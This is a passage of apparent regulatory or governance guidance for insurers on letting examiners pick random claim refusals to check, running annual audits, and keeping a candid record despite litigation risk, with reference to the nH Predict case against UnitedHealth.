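A firm can choose its best example to show the examiner, so the examiner should also choose some. Ten refusals picked at random from the claims log would show whether adjusters normally open the records. The insurer's auditors can run the same check once a year, and the file should include what they find, even if it reflects badly on the insurer.

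A candid file could help someone sue the insurer. In the nH Predict case, the court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its internal AI review board. The insurer should take legal advice on how to keep the file, but without the file it would struggle to show a court or a supervisor that it had acted on its own test results. A named manager in the UK would also have little evidence that they took reasonable steps.
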